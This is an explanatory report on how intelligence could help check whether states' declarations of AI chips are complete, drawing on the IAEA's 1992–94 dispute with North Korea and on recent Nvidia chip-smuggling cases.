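# Intelligence information in judging whether AI chip declarations are complete

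## What a chip declaration is and how intelligence could test it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once, mostly multiplication and addition. Developers use these chips to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does well on many examples, and then to run the models for users. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and its H100, on sale since 2022, has become the standard for comparing AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of such chips working together in a data centre.

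If states agree to limit AI, chips are the easiest part of it to track. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and research ideas move with the people who know them, but a chip has a price, a serial number and a location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) makes its case for verification on the grounds that AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier work needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated.

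If states agreed to limit or track AI chips, each would first give the others a baseline declaration, which covers all the AI chips it holds and where they are. No treaty yet specifies what this declaration must contain. To be useful, it would have to give the address and operator of every site, the models and numbers of chips there, probably their serial numbers, and the date to which the count applies. It would also have to cover chips in warehouses, in transit and out of order, because states could otherwise easily hide chips in those categories. A verifying body, an international organisation with the right to check declarations, would then inspect the sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does for nuclear material.

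Chips differ in power, so a simple count is a poor measure of total computing power. The usual remedy is to convert the count to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same peak speed, although the H200's larger memory lets it do some work faster. If a declaration lists the number of each model as well as the total, others can redo the conversion.

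Drafters would also have to decide which state must declare a chip. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on that practice, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If states declare the chips on their territory, the host country should declare the rented chips, but a host outside the agreement would not. If states declare the chips their companies own, the owner's home state should declare them. Either rule could work, but if a treaty left the choice open, some chips could go undeclared even if every state reported honestly.

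### A true list with something missing

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in forty data centres but leaves out another 150,000 at an undeclared site. In the IAEA's terms, the declaration is correct, because everything it lists is true, but incomplete, because it omits something it should include. The omission is 13 per cent of the state's real holdings of 1,150,000. If the missing chips work together at the undeclared site, they form a hidden cluster.

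The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. If it achieves a third of that in practice, a cluster of 150,000 would do about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in 20,000 seconds, or under six hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows in one place without monitoring, would need about six years on the same assumption.

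Inspectors visit all forty declared sites, count the chips, match the serial numbers and find exactly 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. They would have found the same total if the state had hidden nothing, so the result can't help show whether it hid chips elsewhere. More visits and more careful counting at the declared sites would increase confidence that the declaration is correct, but would add almost no confidence that it is complete.

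The verifying body has two partial ways to detect undeclared chips. Papers at a declared site, such as a delivery note or a technician's log, may mention an undeclared one. The verifying body can also check whether production plus imports, less exports and scrapped chips, equals the declared stock. If a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents but manufacturers' records show 1,150,000 delivered, the gap of 150,000 is visible before anyone has found an undeclared site. This check can miss smuggled chips, which are not recorded under the right name, and domestically made chips, for which the verifying body relies on the state's own figures. A government planning a hidden cluster would therefore use smuggled or domestic chips. The domestic supply may well grow, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own range of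 chips.

### What intelligence could add

A hidden cluster still needs staff, hardware, money and electricity, all of which leave traces away from the declared sites. An engineer, a broker or an official may talk to a foreign intelligence service. The service may also intercept messages between a buyer and a shipper. Payments leave bank records, and hardware shipped across borders leaves customs records.

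Satellite images can help find large groups of AI chips because the chips use so much electricity. With their servers and cooling, 150,000 H100s would draw roughly 200 megawatts, which requires a substation and a lot of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. If the same chips were spread over fifteen sites, each site would draw about 14 megawatts and resemble an ordinary commercial data centre. Newer chips do the same work with less power, which makes them even harder to spot.

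Arms controllers use the term national technical means for a state's own methods of watching others without their consent, such as satellites and signals interception. Different kinds of evidence complement each other. An image can show where a building is but not necessarily what is inside, and customs data may show that servers left Singapore but not where they ended up. A human source can sometimes supply both missing facts, but may be mistaken, lying or working for the other side. Intelligence can uncover hidden chips, but it cannot prove that there are none. A long period without findings is reassuring only to the extent that the services would probably have noticed hidden chips.

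How a report is handled matters as much as how it is collected. For example, a clerk at a freight company might tell a rival state's service that servers for the missing 150,000 chips went to a disused factory. The service may pass this to the verifying body. The IAEA calls such material third-party information, meaning information about one state that another state, an organisation or a person gives voluntarily. The body's analysts would want corroboration, which is support from evidence that does not depend on the same source. A photograph of a new substation beside the factory would add a good deal, but a second service's report would add nothing if it came from the same clerk, however confidently it was worded.

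Once the body has enough information, it can question the state. If the answers are inadequate, it can request a special inspection, the IAEA's term for an inspection beyond the routine visits, used when the information a state has provided is not enough. The IAEA requested one in North Korea in 1993. Some treaties also let one party demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site belonging to another, without waiting for the organisation to decide.

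At each of these steps, more people learn what the service knows. If inspectors ask to see a particular factory in a particular week, the state can infer that somebody talked, and perhaps only six people could have. Revealing intelligence in a way that lets the target find and shut off the person or method behind it is called burning the source. The service therefore faces a disclosure dilemma, because exposing one violation means losing the source that would have revealed the next. It may reasonably withhold a true report for years, and a declaration it knows to be false then goes unchallenged.

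### The main proposals

Three documents from 2025 set out how verification of AI agreements might work, and they give intelligence rather different jobs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review, divide the problem in two. Verifiers must show that declared computing follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing. The second half includes showing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. For all of this the paper proposes six layers:

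1. security features inside the chips
2. taps on the network between chips
3. sensors that measure such things as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence activities

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements. They hold that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. This seems optimistic about the hardware's ability to deal with hidden clusters. A tap monitors only the chips it is wired to, and nobody can install one at a site they do not know about, so verifiers would also need some other way to account for every chip. Baker and colleagues expect the first three layers to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced considerably, while the layers that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Their assessment of intelligence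 is mixed. It has precedents, and a state may be able to gather it without anyone's cooperation, but it is more adversarial than the other layers, harder for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness.

In the same month the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and others. The paper compares several possible agreements and concludes that many of them look verifiable, but that the effort required varies widely. Rules for a few selected data centres need only a handful of mechanisms. Rules that bind all of a state's activities require monitoring equipment throughout its large AI data centres, and installing it would take a major political effort. A complete chip declaration falls in the more demanding group because it covers a whole country.

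The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California goes furthest. It is meant to stop anyone building AI far more capable than humans until that is safe. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

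Under this plan, intelligence agencies would help to compile the baseline as well as audit it. They would work with domestic police to locate existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections as well as their own collection. The draft also allows the United States and China to verify each other independently, on the ground that neither will trust the other or, presumably, rely wholly on a common body. One major weakness is that sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, and no intelligence service will regularly find violations that small, though it might find something like the 150,000. Another, which the researchers concede, is that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

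### Where things stand in December 2026

No state has made a baseline declaration of AI chips, since no agreement requires one. The closest thing to a forum for negotiating one is a new dialogue between the United States and China. The two held a first conversation on AI in September, during their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

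It remains unconfirmed whether that round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had settled on 27 November, but no other outlet has corroborated the date. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still treated the meeting as upcoming. It suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

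Bessent, who leads the American side, had described a similar agenda earlier in the month. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he spoke of giving prompt warnings about serious incidents, comparing good practice in testing models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. The list did not include counting chips or checking anyone's count.

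The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This is the only substantive AI commitment between the two governments, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

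The United States and China are in dispute over AI chips. The United States issued rules on remote access three days before the summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. For now the two governments discuss AI risk as a shared danger and AI chips as a trade weapon, and a chip declaration would require them to treat the two as one subject. It would probably also require an international body with powers of inspection, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

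Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a mechanism for reporting incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government needs domestic rules requiring its companies to report incidents before it can notify the other of one. Chip declarations also depend on domestic reporting rules, because a government cannot declare chips that its companies have never had to report. A first declaration could therefore be incomplete even if no one meant to hide anything.

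## North Korea's 1992 declaration and the special inspection request of 1993

Honest gaps in a first declaration are common in nuclear safeguards, the system of reports and inspections through which the IAEA checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that states make many mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993). Investigation had not cleared up the doubts about North Korea's declaration. The agency had found signs of undeclared plutonium, and the United States had supplied satellite pictures of two places where the evidence might lie. A body that doubted a chip declaration could end up in much the same position, but without the IAEA's ability to take samples.

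### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and they have eighteen months to conclude an agreement with the IAEA. North Korea took more than six years, partly because the agency sent it the wrong form and did not correct the error until the eighteen months were up. This account comes from Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), the first chapter of a history of the crisis by three American officials who worked on it.

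The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea delivered its initial report, the nuclear counterpart of a baseline declaration. The most important site was Yongbyon, a nuclear research centre about 100 kilometres north of the capital. It had a 5-megawatt reactor, in operation since 1986, and a nearly finished building, six storeys high and about as long as two football fields, that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The building was a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, which can be used as the explosive in a nuclear weapon.

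North Korea said it had carried out one reprocessing campaign there, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from the reactor. Brookings gives the declared plutonium as 90 grams. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, puts it at about 100 grams and notes that this is too little for even a crude bomb. A full load of the reactor's fuel would yield about 30 kilograms, enough for about five warheads. North Korea maintained that the first load was still in the reactor. If it had secretly replaced and reprocessed that load, the declared figure was too low by a factor of more than 300.

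### What the samples showed

IAEA inspectors began work in May 1992. They sampled the declared plutonium and the plant's liquid waste. They also took swipes, wiping surfaces with cloth so that a laboratory could identify the particles on them. The agency had only recently gained access to this technique, through its work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, IAEA veterans recall that North Korea agreed to the swipes voluntarily, with no idea how much a laboratory could learn from them.

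A laboratory can learn when plutonium was reprocessed. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different atomic weights. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so a fresh batch starts with almost none and then accumulates it at a known rate. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age of the batch in years is about 20.6 × ln(1 + r). A batch with five americium-241 atoms per hundred remaining plutonium-241 atoms is about one year old, one with ten is about two, and one with sixteen is about three.

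In July 1992 the agency analysed separated plutonium that North Korea had provided and material from the plant's hot cells, the shielded rooms where the chemistry takes place. The amounts of americium differed. According to IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, the agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Imperfect cleaning or mixing of batches can make such dates less certain, so it helped that the agency had another way to check North Korea's account.

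Reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the waste. The proportions of plutonium isotopes depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and reprocessing does not change them, so the plutonium from a reprocessing campaign should match the traces in its waste. At Yongbyon, the declared plutonium and the declared waste did not match. Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. There had to be other waste from the declared plutonium and other plutonium from the declared waste, and neither fitted the history North Korea had given for the fuel.

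The analysis was strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it did not show how much plutonium was undeclared. A drop of waste has the same composition whether it comes from a bottle or a tank. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms, and the agency was still using the same phrase in September 1994. *Presentations by David Albright* goes further and puts the amount at much more than 100 grams, perhaps enough for one or two weapons. The agency's wording is the safer guide because its analysts made the measurements and had good reason to give a number if they could.

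In March 1994 North Korea refused to let inspectors take swipes around a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at the same plant. In a memorandum that appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), its foreign ministry justified the refusal by saying that the agency would use the results to "frame up 'inconsistencies' again".

### The building and the buried site

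The mismatch gave the agency a reason to look for waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but that every kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic metres, and a full reactor load about 6,000.

The agency also had information from a third party about places at Yongbyon that might hold such waste. On 11 and 14 September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two sites. The officials dismissed the first as non-nuclear. The second was a military-controlled building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. They saw a single storey there, with some military equipment in it.

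American satellite photographs taken at different stages of the building's construction later showed the agency a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping. Blix said its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste. Other pictures, from that autumn, showed a second location being covered with earth. The road to it was gone, and there were new trees and shrubs on top. Its layout resembled a waste site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which the agency knew from its work in Iraq. One of the veterans in the PNNL conversations recalls that Russia had supplied both sites. Across the road stood a newer waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors, and Brookings treats this store as a decoy. IPPNW says inspectors briefly visited both disputed sites in September, but according to the agency's own record they had seen only the building.

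CIA analysts fought the State Department to prevent the release of the photographs, but Brookings credits the CIA's director, Robert Gates, with authorising it to strengthen the international case. The Clinton administration, which took office in January 1993, kept to his decision.

### The special inspection clause

Blix first tried a milder approach than a special inspection. North Korea's atomic energy minister had earlier invited agency officials to see any site, declared or not. At a meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 1992, Blix asked to use that invitation to revisit the building and take samples. The minister and his officials replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit, but they did not refuse outright. Further cables failed to secure North Korea's consent. In January, North Korean officials told a senior agency mission to Pyongyang that the sites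 were military and that the agency had no business using information from a third party. An inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in the country without getting to either site.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access under articles 73(b) and 77 of the safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints. He asked for records of past operations and waste, and for samples from both sites. He said the agency had never before used this measure against an undeclared site.

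Article 73(b) allows a special inspection if the agency considers that the information a state has made available, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". An inspection is special if it is additional to the routine ones or gives access to information or places that ordinary inspectors cannot demand to see. The agency does not have to show that the state has cheated, or even that it probably has. The clause does not specify what may lead the agency to consider the information inadequate, so it neither authorises nor forbids the use of another state's intelligence.

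Article 77 is more restrictive. The two sides must consult at once, and the agency may then gain access to further places "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the agency's Board of Governors and then to three arbitrators, which would give the state plenty of time to move whatever it is hiding. Under Article 18, however, if the Board decides that some action is "essential and urgent" for verification, it may call on the state to act without delay, whether or not arbitration has begun. Inspectors still cannot force their way in, but if the state refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons and report this to the Security Council under Article 19.

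### The Board sees the pictures

The minister, Choi Hak Gun, came to Vienna on the weekend of 20 and 21 February. In ten hours of talks, Blix warned him that the Board was about to see satellite pictures of North Korea trying to hide nuclear activities, but Choi offered no access. The Board, which had thirty-five member states, met from 22 to 25 February and went into closed session for the presentation because it included confidential safeguards data. Agency officials explained the discrepancies in the plutonium and the waste, then showed the photographs to an audience that included Libya, which had nuclear ambitions of its own.

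On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. It decided that access to the additional information and the two sites was "essential and urgent", the words of Article 18. China was reluctant to press its ally, and in return for its support, North Korea got a month to comply and the demand was worded only as one for access. The term "special inspections" appears instead in the preamble, where the Board notes Blix's request.

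This presentation took place in February 1993, although one of the veterans in the PNNL conversations, whom the transcript identifies only as Rich, places it at a special Board meeting in March. Blix described the closed session and the pictures to the Security Council six weeks later and dated the meeting to 22–25 February. Brookings gives 22 February. The Board met again on 18 March to respond to North Korea's notice of withdrawal from the NPT. Rich was speaking long after the events and probably confused the two meetings.

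He says people remember the meeting because the agency's staff sought the Board's support for a special inspection, which they already had the authority to request. In PNNL's transcript, he argues that the real change was the Board's acceptance of third-party information. Until then, the Board had held that the staff should not receive or use information that some states could not provide. Afterwards, he says, everyone understood that the agency would accept such information as a routine part of safeguards.

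The resolutions support Rich's claim only indirectly. Neither the February text nor the later ones mention third-party information, so the Board accepted it by looking at the pictures and then acting. The Board came closest to a written endorsement on 18 March, when, knowing that North Korea had called the intelligence a fabrication, it reaffirmed its full confidence in the staff and described their work as impartial. Brookings also makes a narrower claim than Rich does, calling this the first time the agency had used a member state's intelligence "in such a graphic way", which leaves open the possibility of less conspicuous use before. Still, conduct alone can set a strong precedent, and the IAEA later wrote rules for handling such material.

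### From the notice of withdrawal to the Agreed Framework

North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, so the safeguards agreement was still in force. The Board confirmed this on 18 March and repeated its demand. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council.

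The finding of non-compliance rested on North Korea's refusal of access. Blix had listed the articles on cooperation and inspection that North Korea was breaching, and the finding was easy to defend because North Korea openly admitted that it was refusing the special inspection. The Board never had to rule on whether North Korea had lied about its plutonium, so the question that had started the dispute remained unanswered.

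Security Council resolution 825, of 11 May 1993, called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement and asked Blix to keep consulting, but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. From then on it claimed a "unique status" between membership and withdrawal, in which it owed the agency little more than the upkeep of cameras and seals.

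In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor. More than a year earlier, the IAEA had asked to select and set aside certain fuel rods during the unloading, so that it could later measure whether the load was the reactor's first. North Korea did not allow this. By early June the IAEA had permanently lost the chance to do so, according to its *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), and with it one of the few ways to learn whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA.

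A visit by former US President Jimmy Carter that month calmed the crisis, and on 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and the reprocessing plant, and the United States agreed to arrange new power reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts. The agreement put off the dispute over the 1992 declaration, since North Korea had to come into full compliance only before the new reactors received their key nuclear components, which was years away. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that North Korea cited this timetable to keep the agency's safeguards off the liquid waste tanks at the plant. Removing or altering the waste could destroy critical evidence of what had happened before 1992.

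The inspectors never got the samples they had asked for. Their only contact with either site was the visit of 14 September 1992 to the visible storey of the building. According to the IAEA's own history of the case, which runs to January 2003, seventeen rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key issues, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and the agency had never been able to verify the initial report. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a shutdown of the plants, which did not extend to the disputed sites, and left in 2009.

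### North Korea's objection

In its statement of withdrawal, North Korea accused IAEA officials of trying to inspect military bases using intelligence "fabricated by the United States, a belligerent party". It argued that accepting the inspections would legitimise American espionage and that Washington would then demand access to one site after another. It also complained that the agency had ignored North Korea's demand for inspections of American bases in South Korea. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that in September 1993 North Korea told a visiting agency team to apologise for acting on "false information from the third country", cancel the resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account.

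Some of North Korea's objections were fair. The pictures came from the United States, which had fought North Korea, had never signed a peace treaty with it, and chose which pictures to release. The agency could not buy its own because, as the PNNL conversations note, intelligence services still controlled useful satellite images. The request also coincided with Team Spirit, a large American and South Korean military exercise that North Korea regarded as a rehearsal for invasion. A state in that position might refuse to open a military building even if there was nothing nuclear in it, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of guilt.

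The charge of fabrication is much less convincing. Blix answered that the doubts first came from the agency's own samples, which its inspectors had taken from material North Korea presented to them, and that he therefore could not ignore information about possible waste sites. North Korea called the sample results a fabrication too, but never produced an explanation that fitted them. It could have tested the American pictures by letting inspectors enter the lower storey and drill into the mound, and the agency had offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets. Later states have made similar complaints of bias, some with better grounds.

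### What could play the part of the samples for chips

The samples showed that North Korea had reprocessed fuel more often than it admitted and that both plutonium and waste were missing from its account, but not where either was. The pictures could not show what was underground, but they identified two places to look and showed that somebody had been concealing one of them while inspections were going on. Without the samples, Blix would have had only an American photograph of a landscaped mound inside a nuclear centre, which is weak grounds for demanding that a state open a military site.

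Checking a chip declaration would similarly have to start with evidence, gathered by the verifying body itself, suggesting that something is missing. Such evidence is difficult to get for chips because examining the H100s in a declared data centre reveals nothing about those in an undeclared one, whereas a gram of plutonium contains traces of the reactor and campaign that produced it.

Serial numbers are probably the best substitute. Suppose a manufacturer's records show that one buyer received 5,000 servers with eight chips each, and inspectors can find only 4,200 of those servers at declared sites. The state then has to account for 6,400 chips. As with the gloves, inspectors hold one half of the evidence, which implies that the other half exists. The records have the important advantage of coming from outside the state, though a suspicious government may object that the manufacturer is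 American. If smugglers bought the servers under a false name in another country, a worldwide count could still show that the chips were missing, but not which state had them.

Trained models might offer another check. At the training speed assumed earlier, a declared site with 10,000 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days. If the site logged ninety days of training, but inspectors estimate that the resulting model took 10²⁶ operations, about three-quarters of the work must have happened somewhere else. This is closer to the mismatch between plutonium and waste than anything in a warehouse ledger. But the estimate is far less exact than an isotope measurement and requires access to the model, which companies guard closely. A developer could also attribute the gap to a more efficient method. Counters inside a chip that record its hours of use would be easier to read, but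 they could only reveal undeclared use of a declared chip.

Heat is the obvious counterpart to nuclear waste because a large cluster cannot avoid producing it, but it dissipates within hours of a shutdown. Nuclear waste stays in place for decades, so inspectors in 1992 could examine what the plant had produced in 1989.

Because none of these substitutes is as good as the samples, the case against a chip declaration would have to rely more on intelligence than the case against North Korea's did. An accused state could then more easily claim that a rival had invented the evidence. For chips that a state makes itself, inspectors would have to count the output at the factory, and a treaty would have to give them that right from the start. North Korea allowed the swipes in 1992 because it did not know what they could reveal, but a government that makes advanced chips will know what a factory count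 could reveal.

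## What intelligence services can learn about smuggled and hidden AI chips

The best evidence about undeclared chips comes from the smuggling of Nvidia processors into China. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since August 2022, and a black market has developed as a result. Police, prosecutors and journalists have documented parts of it in detail. Most of what intelligence services know about it is secret, but they collect the kinds of payment records, messages and shipping papers that appear in court.

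A smuggled chip can still be declared. Smuggling breaks the exporting state's law, but a declaration is incomplete only if the state where the chip ends up leaves it out. That state could list every smuggled chip it knows of and still miss some that companies had not told it about. Beijing discourages the purchase of American AI chips but often ignores the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A Chinese declaration might therefore omit smuggled chips because either the government or the chips' owners wanted to hide them.

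### Smuggling networks

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. With others, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, found two main traces: shipping papers falsified to disguise the goods and their recipients, and more than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and his company that originated in China.

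Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. They allege that straw buyers ordered chips by falsely claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

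Such evidence can show who paid, which companies handled the goods and how they travelled. It is much less useful for estimating how many chips a country holds. The Wire China puts the number of chips the ring sought at around 7,000, which fits the Justice Department's figure of $160 million at about $23,000 a chip. That figure includes failed attempts, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all 7,000 chips had got through, they would make up less than 5 per cent of the 150,000 in the earlier example of a hidden cluster.

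An intelligence service cannot estimate total smuggling just by scaling up from the shipments it catches, because the number caught depends on how hard officials look. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that the Commerce Department had only 11 export control officers making checks abroad, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. If the department doubled that number and caught twice as many shipments, the amount of smuggling might not have changed.

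A much larger alleged scheme became public in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The company is not a defendant, according to its statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok.

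The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The $510 million is a minimum for the whole scheme, and the $2.5 billion is the most that could have reached China from this manufacturer through this buyer. Any estimate of China's stock depends heavily on where the other $2 billion worth of servers went.

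An intelligence service could compare a buyer's orders with the electricity available to run them in any country, without a source inside the buyer. US officials told Bloomberg that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run what it had bought, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America", not a warning sign. A start-up may well order servers before it has a building, but few could afford to leave $2.5 billion worth of them unused. The shortage of space is therefore good evidence that most of the servers were not working in Thailand, though it can't show that they were working in China.

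The alleged concealment also matters for inspections. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Later, for a Commerce Department inspection, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas and their boxes. A warehouse surveillance camera recorded them doing it.

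A state could use the same trick to evade a treaty. It could declare every chip it owned, put the labels on replicas at the declared sites and run the real servers somewhere else. The declared total would be correct and would match the import records, but the real cluster would be hidden. Inspectors could guard against this by switching on the servers and making the chips do a calculation, which replicas could not do.

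Inspectors would also have to return to sites they had already checked. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips first installed in data centres in countries where they were legal. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), server companies inspected the chips there, and the equipment was then dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia called the idea far-fetched. If the account is right, the inspection results were accurate at the time but soon out of date.

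The most useful evidence in the Super Micro case would probably be the messages on encrypted apps in which the defendants and their associates discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. A delivery address can lead directly to an undeclared site, so it is more useful than a seized crate, which shows only where the crate was.

### Procurement

Procurement intelligence starts with the buyer, whereas smuggling investigations usually start with a suspicious shipment. It uses tenders, customs entries, company registers and sales records, many of which are public or for sale, and is best at identifying who wants chips.

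C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes among the buyers. It counted just 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in their purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. The count includes only chips that the documents name explicitly, and institutions often buy Nvidia chips as part of large contracts with many suppliers. Such records can help identify a laboratory with military connections, but they are almost useless for estimating a national total.

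Customs data can cover far more chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company late in 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. These figures come from press reports collected in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

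This is the closest thing so far to a completeness check on AI chips. Nvidia's on-site count was 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent, below the total from outside records. The missing chips could have been in warehouses, in transit, rented out at other sites or in China. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A verifying body would want to repeat the count, because Nvidia had sold the chips and had an interest in finding them.

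On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This judgment about risk does not require proof that any chip reached China. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

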